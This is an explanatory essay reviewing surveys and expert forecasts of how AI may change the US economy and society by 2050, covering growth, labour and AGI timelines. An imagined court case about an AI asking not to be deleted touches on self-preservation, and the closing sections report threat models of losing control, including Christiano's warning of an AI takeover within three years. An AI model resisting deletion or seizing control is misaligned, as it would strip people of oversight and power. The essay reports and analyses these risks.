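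Some possible changes have no real precedent. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and seven professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad asked them to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly life can go for them.

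The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median probabilities by date were:

| Year | Chance that a digital mind exists by then |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The respondents were asked to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. They expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Their median estimate was that within five years, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. They expected the public to disagree about whether these minds were real, and to support basic protection from harm more readily than full civil rights.

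Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among both digital minds researchers and AI specialists, but only 15% among the forecasters. Most respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to come before AGI, which the survey defined as AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. Their 50% chance of digital minds by 2050 therefore suggests that they expected AGI sooner than the LEAP experts did, though the two surveys defined AGI differently. A larger survey that Caviola and Saad cite gives some support for the 2050 date. In that survey, the median AI researcher and the median member of the US public both gave 2050 as the year by which AI with subjective experience was as likely as not to exist.

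Unlike a fall in fertility, the emergence of subjective experience in digital minds might happen without anyone being able to confirm it, because there is no agreed test for such experience. National accounts would presumably treat a digital mind as software, so GDP would include what it produced but would not measure whether it was suffering.

### Two imagined societies

Suppose one country's output grows 10% a year, so it is about ten times as large in 2050 as in 2026. Robots build the houses, and many diseases have become curable. But voters have reserved a lot of jobs for people, so about 60% of adults still work. Most people marry at around 30, children go to school with human teachers, and the same parties compete in elections.

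In a second country, output grows 2% a year, so in 2050 it is only 1.6 times as large as today. Houses, roads and hospitals look much the same. But a third of adults consider an AI their closest companion, marriage has become unusual, and most teenagers learn at home from AI tutors. Courts are deciding whether an owner may delete an AI that asks not to be deleted.

The first country's economy has grown far more, but relationships between people there have hardly changed, while the second country has become a very different place to grow up in. Someone from 2026 might well find the first easier to live in, despite its wealth. Neither the growth rate nor the labour force participation rate would measure the change in the second.

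The first country is hard to match with a real one. The oil-rich Gulf monarchies come closest, since they became wealthy within a generation and kept their ruling families. But family life changed a great deal even there. Saudi women had about seven children each around 1980 and now have fewer than 2.5. The United States of 1975–2000 is a better precedent for the second country, because marriage and women's work changed greatly there during a period of unremarkable growth. The second country also requires much less advanced AI. Companions and tutors need only good software that people like using, so relationships could change a lot by 2050 even if AGI never arrives and the official growth forecasts are right.

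## Surveys that ask about both AI progress and its effects

Someone may expect only modest change by 2050 because they doubt that AI will improve much, or because they expect even very capable AI to change little. A growth forecast alone can't distinguish these views. Karger and colleagues therefore asked the same people how capable AI would be in 2030, what they expected of the US economy in 2030 and 2050, and how their answers would change if AI progress were rapid.

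### Who took part and what they assumed

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Respondents spent eight hours on it on average, so they probably thought harder than people do in most surveys. But only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished it, and people who will spend a working day forecasting AI may not be typical of their profession. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which changed the results little, but this can't correct for any opinions about AI that made people more willing to answer.

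Respondents first gave the probability of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and write literature reviews like a capable PhD student. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
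- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The average probabilities were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
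| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The four groups gave similar answers, and each thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than slow. The probabilities they gave to moderate or rapid progress already look low, because AI agents in late 2026 often finish day-long software tasks, which is roughly what the slow scenario requires by 2030.

Similar panels have also tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025, AI's benchmark scores had exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations. In spring 2026, the institute asked its LEAP panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. A preview of one Anthropic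 model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Opinions may also have been changing during Karger and colleagues' survey. LEAP members answered a shorter version in February 2026, and the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. The two samples differed, so timing may not be the only reason for the gap.

An earlier LEAP question about similar scenarios asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that these are different. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute then revised both its report and its announcement,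 according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Forecasts for 2050 with and without rapid progress

Without assuming rapid progress, the median AI expert forecast growth of 3.0% a year in the late 2040s, slightly more than the median economist. The table shows the other growth forecasts and further results for 2050:

| | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
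|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation rate | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment rate | about 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of output | 55% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 71% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income | $80,600 | $93,200 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Economists expected labour force participation to fall even if AI progress is slow, with a median forecast of 59.2% for 2050. Karger and colleagues estimated AI's effect as the difference between the forecasts for slow and rapid progress, which is 4.2 percentage points. With about 270 million American adults, that is 11 million fewer people in the labour force, which they rounded to 10 million.

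Rapid progress would give the richest 10% of households their largest share of US wealth since 1939. With annual growth of about 3.5%, the economy would be around 2.3 times its present size by 2050, but median household income would be only about 24% higher than in 2023. A falling labour share explains some of this gap. The rest would require a large rise in inequality among workers, unless the median answers are inconsistent with each other, which is possible because respondents answered each question separately.

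The forecasts for occupations are also surprising. In the rapid scenario, AI can outdo every paralegal and clerical worker by 2030, but the economists expected business and analytical jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, the same share as today. Superforecasters expected 16% and AI experts 18%. The economists also expected care and service work to grow from under half of the labour force to 57%. Many of the economists evidently think people will keep doing office work long after AI can do it.

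Life satisfaction hardly changed in any forecast. Americans rated their lives 6.7 on average in 2024, on a scale where 10 is the best possible life. Economists expected 6.7 in 2050 overall and 6.5 if AI progressed rapidly. Superforecasters expected 7.0 however fast AI progressed.

Respondents were much less sure about the effects of rapid progress than their median forecasts suggest. The median economist gave an 80% chance that growth in that scenario would be between 1% and 7% a year, and the median AI expert gave the same chance to a range of 2.3% to 9.3%. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and found about a 14% chance that labor force participation would be below 45% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Still, no group's median growth forecast was close to 30% a year.

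The survey's design may be part of the reason. Respondents saw charts of past growth while they answered, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge could have anchored their forecasts. When a chart shows growth staying below 5% for decades, a forecast of 4% looks high and one of 20% looks implausible. But a quarter of the AI experts still forecast growth of at least 10% in the rapid scenario.

### An example with two forecasters

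Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the disagreement was about AI and how much was about its effects. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Forecaster A's overall forecast is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4% growth. Forecaster B's is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.4, or about 2.8%. If B accepted A's 40% chance of rapid progress but kept the same growth forecasts, B's overall forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing about two thirds of the gap. If B instead accepted A's growth forecasts but still gave rapid progress a 10% chance, B's overall forecast would fall to 2.6%, slightly further from A's. Their overall forecasts therefore differ mainly because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is.

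With dozens of forecasters, who are also unsure of their own numbers, the same comparison requires a measure of spread. Karger and colleagues use the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They imagine picking a forecaster at random, then a scenario according to that person's probabilities, and then a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario. The variance of the results has four parts:

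1. **Uncertainty about effects:** each forecaster is unsure what growth would be in a given scenario.
2. **Disagreement about effects:** forecasters expect different growth in the same scenario.
3. **Uncertainty about capability:** each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen.
4. **Disagreement about capability:** forecasters give the rapid scenario different probabilities.

The fourth part has a simple formula:

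disagreement about capability = variance of the forecasters' probabilities × (gap in growth between scenarios)<sup>2</sup>

In the example, the probabilities of 40% and 10% are each 15 points from their average, so their variance is 0.15<sup>2</sup> = 0.0225. The two forecasters' pooled average growth is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without, a gap of 5.36 points. Disagreement about capability therefore contributes 0.0225 × 5.36<sup>2</sup> = 0.65 to a total variance of about 6.05. That is 11% of the total, compared with only 3% for disagreement about effects.

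### What the real forecasters disagreed about

The real answers for 2050 look very different from the example:

| Share of total variance | Example | Economists, growth | AI experts, growth | Economists, participation | AI experts, participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about effects | 8% | 75.3% | 65.1% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 19.4% | 31.1% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
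| Uncertainty about capability | 78% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about capability | 11% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

About 80% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the remaining 20% comes from disagreement about how AI of a given capability would affect growth. In the AI experts' forecasts of participation, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for more of the variance than individual uncertainty does.

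One of the calculation's weaknesses is that it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed a lot about how likely each was. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of about 17% or less, while another quarter gave it 60% or more. The method counts this disagreement about capability as disagreement about effects. The error is probably small, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.8 points apart (2.0% and 2.8%). By a rough estimate, the error would account for one or two of the 19.4 percentage points.

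A bigger problem is that the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two people who expect slow progress until then may disagree about AI progress over the following twenty years, and the method also counts this as disagreement about effects. This seems to have happened in the survey. Even assuming slow progress to 2030, a quarter of AI experts forecast growth of at least 4.3% in the late 2040s, which is hard to explain unless they expected AI to catch up later. The scenarios are therefore a poor substitute for asking when AGI will arrive.

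The forecasts for 2030 avoid this problem and give a similar result. Disagreement about effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, while disagreement about capability accounts for 0.3%. However, AI that became extremely capable only shortly before 2030 would have little time to affect growth by then, even if its eventual effects were large.

Respondents may also have pictured different things when they read about rapid progress. Those who departed from the description usually assumed that cognitive work would progress faster than described and robotics more slowly. Karger and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the description's vagueness did little harm. But leaving out capable robots removes much of the reason to expect explosive growth. An economist who left them out and forecast 3.5% growth might still agree with Erdil and Besiroglu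 about what AI and robots together would do.

Finally, Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% a year in the pooled analysis so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. A forecast of 30% counted as 10%. Without the cap, disagreement about effects would look larger, but the gap between the scenarios would too, and that would increase the share due to capability.

### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

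Cunningham compared 14 published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and reached the opposite conclusion. Karger and colleagues quote him as saying, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, rather than over its present impact, how quickly it will spread, or how easily it can replace people.

At first sight, his comparison supports this. Twelve of the 14 forecasts add less than three percentage points to annual growth, and most of those assume that AI takes over or speeds up a limited share of tasks. The other two, Korinek and Suh's 18% and the 30% from GATE, come from models in which AI eventually does every task.

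A better test holds the amount of automation fixed. In GATE, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. For the same share, Acemoglu's formula gives a total productivity gain of 0.30 × 15.4% = 4.6%, which is less than half a percentage point a year over a decade. Some of this difference still comes from assumptions about AI, because the AI in GATE keeps getting better at tasks it has already automated, while Acemoglu assumes a fixed cost saving. But much of it comes from assumptions about economics, because only GATE includes a feedback loop between output and AI.

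Karger and colleagues' result also depends on whom they asked. Their figures imply that economists expected growth in the late 2040s to be only about 1.4 points higher with rapid progress than without it. With a gap that small, even strong disagreement about capability adds little variance to the growth forecasts. If everyone had instead expected a gap of 16 points, the difference between growth in Korinek and Suh's model and growth of 2%, the same spread of probabilities would have contributed more than 100 times as much variance. Disagreement about capability would then have accounted for more of the variance than disagreement about effects.

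People who already believe that AGI would cause explosive growth disagree mostly about when or whether AGI will arrive. That isn't the main disagreement among economists in general, because most of them don't expect explosive growth even from AI that beats people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues' survey is better evidence about this wider debate than the published forecasts are, because they told all respondents to assume the same AI capabilities, whereas the forecasts differ in their assumptions about both AI and economics.

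Cunningham's experience suggests a way to reconcile the two findings. In a 2026 draft he wrote that after two years of working on the economics of AI, he had never really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that it might happen and that "things would go bananas". Some economists in the survey may likewise have nominally accepted the rapid scenario while picturing a better chatbot. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about economics would disappear once they took the scenario literally. We can't tell from the survey how many respondents this applies to.

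It also matters whether slow adoption counts as part of AI progress or part of the economics. Cunningham treats it as part of the economics, as do Karger and colleagues. The Carnegie Endowment's (2026) review of the debate about AI and jobs combines the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption into one of two core disputes. There are good reasons to combine them, since AI that can install itself would face fewer barriers, but doing so makes it impossible to tell whether people disagree about AI or about its effects.

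### LEAP's forecasts of AI's impact

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel in April and May 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The average probabilities were:

| Level | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

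On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. The same survey implies only about a 20% chance of strictly defined AGI by 2039. Many experts therefore seem to think that AI could transform society without outperforming skilled professionals in every non-physical occupation. The comparison is rough because the 35% figure is an average and the 20% figure comes from medians. A few very high answers can raise an average without affecting the median.

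These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the panel's views on growth. In February 2026, the median LEAP expert forecast growth of 3% a year in the late 2040s and gave only a 10% chance that it would exceed about 6%. Some of the same people must expect AI to be about as important as agriculture without the economy growing much faster than it did after the Second World War. They may be thinking of effects that GDP leaves out, or they may have answered two different questions without comparing them. People tend to give larger answers when asked about historical importance than when shown a chart of past growth.

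Experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had in summer 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, the superforecasters' increase corresponds to about 2.5 times as much impact. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

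An average level also understates how much the top of the scale matters. If electricity's impact counts as 1, agriculture's is 10 and that of the rise of humans is 100. The experts' probabilities then give an average impact of about 14, four fifths of which comes from the 11% chance of level 10. The levels are too loosely defined for the figure of 14 to be reliable, but the calculation shows how someone who considers level 8 most likely could still care mainly about level 10.

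The panel also forecast how AI would affect people over the next 20 years. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected its overall effect on the United States to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Most experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems (73%) and at making difficult decisions (58%).

Relationships were the exception: about 68% of experts, 67% of the public and 51% of superforecasters expected people to become worse at forming meaningful ones. This is one of the few forecasts on which experts and the public agree. The expected decline is in some tension with Karger and colleagues' forecasts of nearly constant life satisfaction, although better health or higher incomes could make up for weaker relationships.

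### A pilot study and a forum poll

The experts and superforecasters in METR's 2025 pilot survey disagreed far more about the effects of faster AI progress than about how likely that progress was. The questions about effects covered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

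This gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. They raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the superforecasters had started so low that their estimates stayed low. Doubling both groups' estimates, for example, would raise 20% to 40% but 0.4% to only 0.8%.

This supports Karger and colleagues' finding that people disagree about effects even when they assume the same progress. But the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did, so the two groups were partly imagining different AI. The pilot had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so its results are suggestive at most.

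Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom take the possibility of AGI seriously, expect much less delay between AGI and its effects than economists do. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, their median date was 2035 for AI that can do experts' intellectual tasks and about 2038 for a "singularity", which could mean explosive growth or a point beyond which prediction fails. The median year by which they expected the world to "get crazy" was also 2035, but when the poll's organiser matched each person's answers, people typically expected this about three years after AGI.

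Anyone on the forum could vote, and people who work on AI were probably more likely to, so the dates are weak evidence of wider opinion. The definition of "crazy" was also extremely loose, with suggested examples ranging from unemployment above 20% in most countries to AI disrupting the voter's personal plans. The organiser expected craziness six years before AGI, partly because Epoch AI's modelling had suggested world growth of 10% a year before 2029. One commenter put the chance of AGI by 2035 below 1 in 10,000.

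## Why people who agree on AGI dates expect different futures

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey disagreed far more about how AI of a given capability would affect growth than about how capable AI would become. People can disagree about AI's effects for different reasons. One person might expect governments to block AI, while another might expect every firm to use it without output rising much.

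### Five steps from AGI to a transformed 2050

Suppose a "transformed" 2050 means that people are still in charge and output is at least five times today's. If growth stayed at 2% until 2035, output would then have to grow about 10% a year for 15 years. For AGI to cause this, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody builds it.
2. Governments allow its use in most of the economy.
3. Firms and households adopt it early enough to matter by 2050.
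4. No bottleneck holds output down.
5. People stay safe and keep control of it.

Imagine two forecasters, Anna and Ben, who both give an 80% chance that AGI will exist in 2035. Each later probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Built | 80% | 80% |
| Allowed | 90% | 60% |
| Adopted | 90% | 50% |
| No bottleneck | 80% | 30% |
| Safe and under control | 80% | 90% |
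| **All five** | **41%** | **6%** |

Anna's probability of a transformed 2050 is more than six times Ben's, although they agree about AGI and their estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of three. Ben is more optimistic about control because he expects AI to spread slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. Anna also gives a 10% chance that the first four steps happen and people then lose control. That would change the world too, so her total probability of a 2050 very unlike today is just over 50%.

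Multiplying probabilities like this can make almost anything look unlikely, because it's hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If governments had allowed AGI nearly everywhere, it would probably be reliable and popular, so Ben should expect faster adoption in that case than he does now. Raising his odds to 70% for adoption and 50% for bottlenecks would more than double his total, to 15%. The steps also don't have to happen in order, since an AI that escaped human control wouldn't need firms to adopt it first.

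### Where well-known forecasters stand

Dates for AGI and expectations of change combine in almost every way:

| AGI date | Growth stays ordinary | Rapid progress, familiar private life | Explosive growth or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| By about 2030 | | Altman | *AI 2027* authors |
| 2030s | Karpathy (October 2025) | | Alexander |
| 2040 or later | Narayanan and Kapoor | | Erdil |

Karpathy expects AGI sooner than Erdil does, but he expects much slower growth. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find it. The first iPhone had no App Store, and its benefits arrived so gradually that they blended into the existing trend. He expects the same of AI. In a call centre, for example, AI might take 80% of the calls while people handle the rest and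 supervise it.

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work for five years and found that going from 90% to 99% reliability took about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. He therefore doubts that a fully flexible artificial worker will suddenly appear.

Patel replied that AGI would be labour itself, like billions of extra people who could start companies and find their own place in the economy. He pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades when they had plenty of workers and were catching up with richer places. Karpathy answered that computers had already replaced a lot of labour without changing the growth rate. But he defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, which computers have never been able to do. His forecast of 2% growth seems to depend on AI reaching that point very gradually. He said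 he was willing to be convinced either way.

Karpathy has since become more impressed by AI. He thought coding agents crossed a threshold in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to build a team that uses its model Claude to speed up research on training new models (Buntz 2026, *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*). By October he was saying that progress seemed to be speeding up sharply for a small group of people, while most professionals still saw only a modest benefit (Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*). None of these remarks is about economic growth, so they don't show whether he still expects 2%.

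Erdil's date is later because he doubts that better software alone can set off a feedback loop of explosive AI progress. He told Patel that the evidence for such a loop, with a fixed supply of chips and data, was too weak to give it much credence. His growth models still predict explosive economic growth once AI and robots can do all the work. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

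*AI 2027* predicts both early AGI and enormous change, on the grounds that automated AI research will speed up everything that follows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither, because they think AI will spread slowly, as described earlier.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff had already started and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, was close. He expected science to speed up and robots to help build more robots. But he also thought that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that they would quickly take each new wonder for granted. He could therefore agree with *AI 2027* about technology while expecting much more of ordinary life to survive, though OpenAI benefits if the public finds rapid change reassuring.

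### Scott Alexander's dates and gaps

Alexander separates the date of AGI from what happens afterwards. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives these odds:

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Time from AGI until AI does half of those jobs | under 3 years | under 10 years | not given |
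| Time from AGI until AI clearly surpasses top geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| Time from AGI until AI could achieve a century of technological progress in a year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

He bases his median of ten years for the diffusion gap on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure. He attributes almost all of the probability of a gap longer than ten years to regulation.

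Adding Alexander's two medians, 2034 and ten years, suggests that AI will do half of knowledge work by 2044. But in the story he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. The story may still be consistent with his odds, because the sum of two medians isn't always the median of the total.

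To see why, divide his odds for AGI into four equally likely cases, with AGI arriving in 2027, 2030, 2039 or 2060. Do the same for the diffusion gap, with gaps of 2, 6, 14 and 30 years. These numbers are invented but fit the odds he gives. If the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, there are 16 equally likely dates by which AI does half of knowledge work:

| AGI arrives | 2-year gap | 6-year gap | 14-year gap | 30-year gap |
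|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | 2033 | 2041 | 2057 |
| 2030 | 2032 | 2036 | 2044 | 2060 |
| 2039 | 2041 | 2045 | 2053 | 2069 |
| 2060 | 2062 | 2066 | 2074 | 2090 |

Of the 16 dates, seven are 2044 or earlier, the eighth is 2045 and the ninth is 2053. Their median is therefore around 2049, five years later than the sum of the median AGI date and the median gap. A gap can't be shorter than zero but can last for decades, so a long gap often outweighs a short one. The median of the 16 dates would be 2044 only if the earliest AGI always came with the shortest gap, the next earliest with the next shortest, and so on.

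The most likely story can also be earlier than the median. Alexander's odds imply a chance of AGI of about 3.6% a year between 2027 and 2034, but only 2.3% a year from then until 2045. Late dates have a lot of probability in total, but it is spread thinly over many years. (Taken literally, his 25% chance by 2027 would make the very near future likelier still, so 2031 is probably best read as a typical case.)

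The gaps in his table also overlap, since they all start with AGI. Adding ten years for diffusion and then another ten for AI that can achieve a century of progress in a year would count the same years twice. In Alexander's story, that AI appears in the late 2030s, while offices are still handing over their work, and helps speed up the rest of the economy.

### What the two sides of the *AI 2027* debate agree on

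Later in 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a joint essay in Asterisk with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply, including learning and working independently. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that when AI automates one task, people will move to another, and that industries will hand over work gradually.

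They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful, but they don't expect this to happen. They think nobody can finish strong AGI in a laboratory, because it has to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In terms of Anna and Ben's five steps, they think building AGI and adopting it are largely one process, so it makes little sense to fix a date for the first and then argue about the second.

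Several observations that might seem decisive would therefore not show which side is right. Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. The essay doesn't include a test that would distinguish the two views, but the two groups said they were working on one together.

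If AI takes over AI research completely, the two views can be tested by how well the resulting systems do unfamiliar jobs. It would count strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor if the systems could soon do these jobs well without years of practice in real workplaces. It would count against *AI 2027* if they still needed long, supervised practice in each new kind of work.

METR found that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that this is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but not that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything. People who expect AGI late usually doubt the second claim, because data from outside AI research may be slow to collect.

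Some of this agreement no longer holds. In the essay, both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the three *AI 2027* authors gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Lifland and colleagues thought something similar could well arrive before 2028. The essay also predicted that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently. That looks wrong for mathematics, where AI has since solved famous open problems.

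### A negotiated pause

Governments could also delay the most powerful AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China might postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the plan depends on joint regulation with China, because the US government in the scenario fears that China would carry on if the US slowed down alone.

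Even this slower path would transform the economy. A summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, mentions "economic growth roughly doubling every year". This could mean that output doubles every year, which is 100% annual growth, or that the growth rate doubles, which would take 3% growth to 96% in five years. On either reading, delaying superintelligence would not keep growth modest if AI could already do most human work.

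A strict pause on AI development could keep economic growth in 2050 close to the official forecasts, even if companies knew how to build far more powerful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes waiting until superintelligence can be developed safely, which might take decades. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Someone looking only at growth under such an agreement might wrongly conclude that AI had been overrated.

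Alexander's dates all assume no international pause, but he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed one before people lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. He thinks it could give people 20 to 50 more years. AI does half of knowledge work by 2050 in eight of the table's 16 cases, which is a 50% chance if the cases are equally likely. If there were a 40% chance of a pause, and a pause always delayed this past 2050, the chance would fall to 30%.

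He is less optimistic about talks starting now. Even if the US government wanted a pause today, he thinks negotiations with China would have only a 15% chance of producing a good one. A complete halt might also fail eventually, because better technology would let small groups build dangerous AI that neither government controlled. And a long pause would leave other dangers in place. He very roughly puts the chance that humanity would destroy itself during a 30-year pause at 5% each through biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social decline, or about 14% in total.

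### War

Fear of superintelligence could also cause a war before superintelligence exists. Astral Codex Ten mentions the possibility that countries about to lose the AI race would use nuclear weapons against those about to win. Fear of what AI would soon do would be enough to start such a war, so it could happen while AI had barely affected economic output.

A war doesn't necessarily make long-run growth forecasts wrong. Charles Jones's straight line from 1929 stayed close to actual US output per head despite the Second World War. But the United States fought that war mostly abroad, and no 20th-century trend includes a large nuclear war. Even a smaller conflict could delay AGI for years if it destroyed some of the few factories that make advanced chips.

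### Losing control during ordinary growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first researchers to warn that AI could kill everyone. In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until that suddenly happened. He thought regulation and slow institutions would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. He pointed out that designing a vaccine can already take as little as a day, while approving and producing it takes far longer. These delays would not stop a superintelligence that could build its own technology, because it would not need anyone's approval.

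Christiano argued that because companies try to make AI useful, less powerful systems should raise growth before more powerful ones arrive. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky's order of events has a partial precedent, though. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, well before world growth accelerated sharply.

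Growth might also speed up with little warning, even if AI improves smoothly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* splits the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows 2% a year. Total growth is 2.1% in the first year, 3.4% in the fifth, and 31% in the tenth. Anyone who waited for growth to leave its normal range would have only a few years to react.

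Christiano himself now considers the danger urgent. In three public lectures in November 2026, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he warned of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and not even the US president could stop them. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes it is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast. A takeover so soon would almost certainly come before world output had doubled.

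Christiano stresses that he has no quantitative model and that any number he gives is a subjective opinion. His views have changed quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By November he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, from 50% to about two thirds. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year.

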